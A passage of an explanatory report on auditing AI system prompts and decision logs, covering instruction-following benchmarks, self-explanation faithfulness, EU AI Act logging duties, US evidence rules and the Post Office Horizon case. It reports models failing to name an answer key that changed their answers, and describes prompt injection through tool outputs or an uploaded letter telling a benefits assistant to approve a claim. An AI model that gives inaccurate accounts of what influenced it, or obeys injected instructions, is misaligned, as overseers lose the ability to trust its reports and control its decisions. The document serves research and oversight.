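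Overlap between passages caused a similar problem. On the largest model, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest alone raised accuracy as much as all six did. But removing those three eliminated only 44% of the gain, presumably because the other passages contained much of the same information.

Some methods divide the credit for an answer into percentages, which can be misleading. In one analysis of factual questions, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives 10% to the system prompt, 25% to the question, 29% to the words the model had already written and 36% to the chat template's markers, with much of that last share going to a start marker with no content. When the researchers left the model's own words out of the calculation, about half of the highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. The 10% figure therefore depends heavily on what the analyst counts,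 so it would be a mistake to read it as a share of responsibility.

### How reliably models follow system prompts

System prompts outrank user messages, but only some models follow them reliably enough for an investigator who cannot rerun a decision to assume that the model did so. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts, the system prompt set a rule and the user asked for something that would break it. In others, the user set a task and a tool's output, such as an email or a web page, contained a conflicting instruction.

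On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, and the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with a tool's output. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models respected limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but followed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time.

The wording of the system prompt also affected compliance. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, compliance with the rule averaged 78.3% when the system prompt simply stated it and 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. An investigator who has only a summary of the rule therefore lacks the exact wording, which could affect the result.

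Models probably fail less often than this on ordinary claims, because the researchers designed the conflicts to cause failures. In control tests of the system prompt without a conflict, the models passed 96.6% of the time. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company with a commercial interest in showing such weaknesses, and they plan to release the test material only after peer review. But the tool results are a good reason to log retrieved text as well as the prompt. If a claimant's uploaded letter contained an instruction to approve the claim, the system might approve it because of that instruction and not because of the council's rules.

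Even evidence that a model registered an instruction internally does not show that the instruction influenced its decision. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined models' internal activity and found stronger signs of conflict when a user contradicted the system prompt than when the conflict involved social cues, such as an appeal to authority. Yet the models resolved only the social conflicts consistently. A model can apparently detect that two instructions conflict and still not favour the one that should take priority.

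Even when a prompt has a clear effect, the effect may be a general tilt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. They separated two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share to a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

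The average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing harmful requests and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering. All 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts, while the effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this drop in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

The three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and the requests were nothing like grant claims. If the pattern carries over, an instruction to the council's assistant to be strict would mostly affect borderline claimants, including some who qualify. A test on clear-cut claims would not show this effect, so the investigator should use the disputed claim and others close to it.

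Someone also has to sort the rerun answers into refusals and other outcomes. A language model can do this, but *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that automated judges often prefer an answer that obeys the user and breaks the system prompt. On a test set where such conflicts were common, most judges did significantly worse than guessing. The investigator should check a sample by hand or, better, have the judge record only the decision in each answer, not whether it was right.

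### Asking the model why

It would take less work to ask the assistant why it refused the claim. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a useful standard for such answers, under which an explanation is faithful if it mentions a change to the input when that change altered the decision and omits the change otherwise.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar standard to eleven leading commercial models. They asked questions with a user's suggested answer, then repeated each question four times without it. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it and gave that answer in at most one of the four reruns. Each model had to end its answer by naming any information it had relied on.

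Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did so in 10%. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. GPT-5.5 distinguished somewhat better between the two, naming the suggestion in 55% of cases where it was influential and 23% where it made no difference.

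The researchers also put an answer key in the system prompt, marked for grading only. The key changed GPT-5's answer in eight cases and GPT-5 mini's in 14, and neither model named it in any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 92% of 40 cases. The GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini samples are small, and the request for sources mentioned users, documents and passages but not system prompts. The "grading only" label may also have discouraged disclosure. Still, the results differ enough between models that an investigator shouldn't rely on a model's explanation without first testing that model.

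Training can make models' statements about what influenced them more accurate, though so far it has helped little with system prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on examples in which reruns had shown whether the information mattered. On user suggestions, the models' balanced accuracy (0.50 is guessing) rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On notes in the system prompt, which the training examples did not include, one model improved only from 0.62 to 0.63. The researchers recommend using such statements alongside reruns, not in place of them.

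Models also have trouble predicting what an edit to their prompt would do. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a short false statement in a mathematics problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. The researchers chose this example to illustrate failure. Across their full benchmark, current models showed some skill but scored well below the maximum.

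In another of their examples, an instruction may have had an effect that its text does not suggest. They told Claude Opus 4.7 to use variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_` in a short program. Those names resemble commands used to write loops, but the instruction did not ask for a loop. The model had predicted no change, but it wrote a loop in all five runs with the instruction and in two of five without it. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 12, so the result does not prove a side effect, but it is a reason to test for one.

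A model's explanation of its behaviour can suggest which instruction to remove first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The investigator should avoid coaching the model, however. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that prompting models to pick out the evidence first made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful to their behaviour.

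### Whether to audit behaviour or prompts

If the text of a prompt is an uncertain guide to what a model does, auditors could concentrate on the model's behaviour. Anna Neumann, Holli Sargeant and Jat Singh, researchers at Cambridge and Duisburg-Essen, argue for this in an August 2026 Tech Policy Press article on how a regulator should decide whether a model is safe.

They see two main risks in judging a system by its prompt. A regulator could certify the developer's intentions, because a well-written instruction may have little effect. A developer could also write a prompt that satisfies the regulator while shaping the model's behaviour by other means, such as further training. They add that a model may interpret instructions like "be truthful" differently from a regulator. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) similarly concludes that governance requires testing what prompts do.

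Gupta and Tanwisuth found that readiness to refuse varied far more with the model than with the type of prompt. A regulator who approved a prompt after seeing it work in one model would know little about its effect in another.

But behavioural tests describe what a system tends to do, and responsibility for a past decision can depend on what someone told it to do. The council's assistant might have refused the woman with £12,000 in savings because an employee had changed the prompt, or because the model did not follow an instruction to refer her claim. The letter could be identical in both cases, and tests on the restored prompt would not distinguish them. The council would need to ask who made and approved the edit in the first case, and in the second, why it relied on a model that did not follow its rules and perhaps what the provider had promised.

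An instruction can also matter when it has no effect. If someone told the assistant to refuse every claim from one street and the assistant did not follow that instruction, a behavioural audit would find nothing wrong with the decisions, but the council would still want to know who wrote the instruction.

In their article, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh accept that version records can help establish who changed instructions, when and why. They want developers to document why changes were made and who approved them. They also want evidence of what each prompt does, with new tests after every update. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), Singapore's draft guidance on testing AI applications also proposes checking how system prompts affect behaviour such as disclosing data.

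The council could do this by running a fixed set of claims with and without each new instruction before approving it, and filing the results with the instruction's text. Three months later, an investigator would have a measurement from the original model, which the provider may since have withdrawn. The results would be most useful for claims similar to those in the test set. The investigator would still need to rerun the claim of the man with the missing page.

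## What regulators and courts ask of such records

Regulation affects which records an operator has to keep. In a legal dispute, the two sides may disagree about whether the logged instructions are genuine. Rules of evidence determine whether a court will accept the records and who has to prove that nobody changed them.

### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its main logging duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The council in the example is British, but a council in an EU country running the same assistant would probably be covered.

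Article 12 defines these events by their purpose. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, which reproduces the wording from before the 2026 amendments, the log must help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification";
- monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- monitor its operation in the hands of the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer.

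Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not include prompts or instructions.

The Act's term "substantial modification" provides the best argument for logging prompt edits. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An edit that makes the system refuse requests it used to refer elsewhere might qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake would not. An operator can't reliably tell which edits qualify without a record of them, so it makes sense to log them all. But the article doesn't explicitly require this, and an operator could argue that a version label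 is enough.

Engineers face the same uncertainty. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, recommends an inference log, which records each use of the model so that engineers can find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. The log would include the instructions if the operator saved the whole resolved prompt as the input, but not if it saved only the claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. The edit to version 14 would be such a failure if the team leader made it.

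Articles 19 and 26(6), as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers respectively to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides differently. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so a deployer does not have to keep records that only its model provider holds. The investigator in the council's case arrived after three months and would have found the log, but after seven months it might have been deleted. Even a surviving log might contain only the label "version 14".

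None of these three articles requires hashes, signatures or write-once storage, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. This requirement should apply to a weakness like the one in McKinsey's Lilli, but it applies less clearly to an employee who logs in with a valid password.

The duties are also not yet in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the start dates set by the Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026. They are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

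Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging that was still a draft in 2025. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a European version to support the Act. Following a European standard is voluntary, but it creates a legal presumption of compliance once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

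### Rules of evidence in the United States

US federal courts have no special rule for prompt logs. A party that wants to use one has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this standard as low. The judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find the item genuine, and the jury can still decide that it is not.

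Several rules may apply to the same log:

| Federal rule | What the party presenting the log shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | The system that produced the log gives accurate results | Whether the log is reliable enough to prove the disputed point |
| 902(13) | A qualified person certifies that an electronic system generated the record | Whether the information in the record is reliable |
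| 902(14) | A qualified person certifies that the data is a true copy, usually by comparing hashes | Whether someone changed the original before the copy |
| 803(6) | Someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time, as a regular practice of the organisation | Whether the source or method was untrustworthy |

A hash certificate under Rule 902(14) can be correct and still mislead. Suppose an expert copies the council's prompt store three months after the refusal, and the stored text and the copy in court both have the hash 5e1c…. The match proves only that the court has the text that was in the store on the day of copying. At 11:20 on the disputed Tuesday, the application was using a prompt with the hash b207…. To prove what was in the store at that time, the party needs a hash recorded when the decision was made and a reason to believe that nobody has altered that record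 since.

Rule 902(13) has a similar limit. Furman quotes its official note, which says that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". The certificate saves the cost of bringing a witness to court to introduce the log, but the other side can still challenge the entries.

Rule 803(6), the business records exception, deals with hearsay, broadly a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that it is true. An automatic entry may not count as hearsay because no person made a statement, but a note in the change history that reads "restored approved wording" was written by an employee, who could have been lying. The exception can admit such a note without the employee's testimony. Once the organisation has shown that it made the record in the regular way, the opponent must show that the source or method was untrustworthy.

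Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would set a higher standard for some AI evidence. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and the same output from a person would count as expert opinion. The party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the rule was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee declined to advance it. The Committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. The new draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

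Even if courts adopt Rule 707, it probably won't apply to the prompt log itself, which is an ordinary computer record and not an opinion. It could apply if a caseworker gave the court another model's judgement that the refusal followed the council's rules. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges look at what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An operator who had kept the resolved prompt and the model's settings could answer those questions much better.

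The Committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. The party challenging an item would first need enough evidence to support a finding that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The other party would then have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. The Committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents had dealt with a deepfake issue. The draft would not cover a false hash that an employee typed into a database, although this would damage a prompt log as much as an AI fabrication would.

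### System prompts in procurement and litigation

The US government accepts system prompts as evidence in one area of procurement. A July 2025 executive order on "unbiased AI" requires language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. The order says the guidance for agencies must let vendors be transparent about any ideological judgements by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. The Office of Management and Budget issued this guidance in December 2025.

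Disclosure is a reasonable first step because an agency can read a prompt and object to it. But the order does not set out how to check that the disclosed text is the text the model receives, or that it stays the same after the agency signs the contract. For more assurance, an agency could ask for notice of each change and a dated hash of every later version.

In litigation, parties have so far fought more over conversations with AI systems than over the instructions given to those systems. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The case shows that a US court will order disclosure of AI logs on a very large scale, but a log of what users and the model wrote doesn't necessarily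 contain the system prompt.

Companies may resist disclosing their prompts by claiming them as trade secrets. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that the tool's system prompt was a trade secret and that Pathway had used deceptive inputs to extract it. Confidentiality need not prevent an investigation, since a court can restrict access to a document to the parties' lawyers and experts. Neither case was about whether a logged prompt matched the one in use.

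British criminal courts may have to deal with that question as prosecutors make more use of AI. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that could undermine their case, and the government plans to modernise how they search for it. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of a fraud investigation with five million documents. A system told to look for evidence of fraud may find words like "scheme" or "fake" but miss an ordinary-looking email that helps the accused. Choosing the model and writing the prompt are therefore part of deciding what to disclose. If someone changed the prompt halfway through the search, the defence would need both versions to find out which instructions the system had applied to which documents.

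### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-known British example of misplaced trust in computer records is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained for Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions in bulk.

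A group of subpostmasters had already won a High Court case, *Bates v Post Office*. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause apparent shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the earlier version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if someone in the branch had entered it. The Post Office had previously denied that such remote changes were possible.

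If no one but the subpostmaster could make entries under their name, a false entry would be strong evidence against them. The court found that others could make entries that looked the same, so the record alone could not show who was responsible. The court did not attribute every shortfall to a remote edit.

Prompt logs carry the same risk. Suppose the council accuses a caseworker of wrongly refusing the claim at 11:20 and points to version 14 as proof that the assistant would have referred it. The evidence that would clear the caseworker is in the prompt store's access records, which the council controls. If the court simply accepts the log, the caseworker has to find a fault in a system they cannot inspect.

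Defending such a case is also expensive. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists poor disclosure, high costs and a lack of technical knowledge among the obstacles the subpostmasters faced. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

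One person's case may also be too little to show a pattern. Computer Weekly first reported on Horizon in 2009 through the stories of seven subpostmasters, whose similar problems were more informative together than individually. The council's six refusals are comparable, but a claimant would need the council's records of other people's claims to see the pattern.

### Reform in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales once required more proof. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 applied to computer evidence in criminal cases. As Baroness Chakrabarti summarised it in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), the party relying on the evidence had to show that there had been no improper use of the computer, that it had been working properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed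 the section in a 1999 Act, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

Courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Expert Witness Institute explains in its *Call for Evidence* that if someone shows the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that the software was working.

This presumption is poorly suited to silent changes. In the case of version 14, the prompt store, the assistant and the log all worked as designed. A court could accept that the system was working correctly and still not know who had changed the instructions. The old section 69 dealt with this more directly, because it covered improper use as well as faults.

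The government began reconsidering the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed that April. According to EWI, the Ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. It is unclear which description fits a prompt log. The assistant generates the refusal letter, but the application arguably just records the prompt, so the reform might apply to the letter and not to the instructions that could explain it.

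Peers tried to move faster through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it to give ministers time to respond. A redrafted version came before the House on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, said a meeting with the minister had given him the impression that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. Baroness Kidron welcomed the engagement but called the expected change a "quick fix" that did not quite address the presumption itself. Parallel Parliament records both remarks.

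There was little public sign of new rules in the following months. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) and *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), contain no item on computer evidence. At the June meeting, the Committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers is also common law, so the Committee might be able to require better notice and disclosure but not abolish the presumption. The Bill became the Victims and Courts Act on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament.

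The dispute between the council and the woman with £12,000 in savings is not a criminal case, so rules for criminal trials would not automatically help her. Arbuthnot asked the minister to consider the Civil Procedure Rules too.

### Who should have to prove integrity

Supporters of the present approach argue that courts could not function if every computer record needed separate proof. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* points out that a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents, and that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could delay trials. Supporters consider most records accurate, so they think it is more efficient to examine only those that someone has reason to doubt.

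The Ministry also attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It argues that a different presumption would not have stopped a party from misleading the court. A dishonest operator could indeed give false assurances under any rule, but a different presumption would have required the operator to produce evidence of Horizon's reliability, which might have exposed the remote access earlier.

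Those who want to change the burden argue that the person challenging a record usually lacks the means to do so. PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry that the present burden is unmanageable for defendants, and cited the subpostmasters' inability to rebut the presumption. NACDL (2026), a US defence lawyers' association's comments on Rule 707, similarly argues that a witness who merely operates an AI system may know little about how it works, which leaves the defence to investigate its reliability.

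A simple calculation shows why access matters. Suppose 5% of disputed logs are wrong, and a challenger who can inspect the system finds the problem in 90% of those cases. If that challenger finds nothing, the chance that the log is wrong falls to

(0.05 × 0.10) / (1 − 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.5%.

Now suppose the challenger has only a letter and would find the problem 5% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance is

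(0.05 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 4.8%.

The figures are invented and assume that no challenger finds a problem in a correct log. But they show that a failed challenge is good evidence for a log only if the challenger had a real chance of finding a problem. Treating both failures alike would reward the operator for keeping its system closed.

Other countries seem to manage with stricter rules. Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to a letter from the minister, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He added that their criminal courts still function. This second-hand summary doesn't show how strictly courts apply the requirements or what they cost.

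The case for putting the burden on the operator is stronger for prompt logs than for computer records in general. The operator, unlike a claimant, can choose what to log and who can edit it, and can store hashes and deposit them with an outsider at little cost. The objection about delay is also weaker, because one set of records can cover thousands of decisions.

A court could still avoid a full inquiry into every complaint by proceeding in stages. When a claimant gives a specific reason to question the instructions, such as a refusal that contradicts the published rules, the operator would first disclose the prompt's text, its change history and the access records for that day. If these were missing or inconsistent, the operator would have to prove which instructions the model had received. For version 14, the council would need a record made at 11:20 and evidence that the person who edited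 the prompt could not also have edited that record. The restored wording and a matching label would not be sufficient proof.
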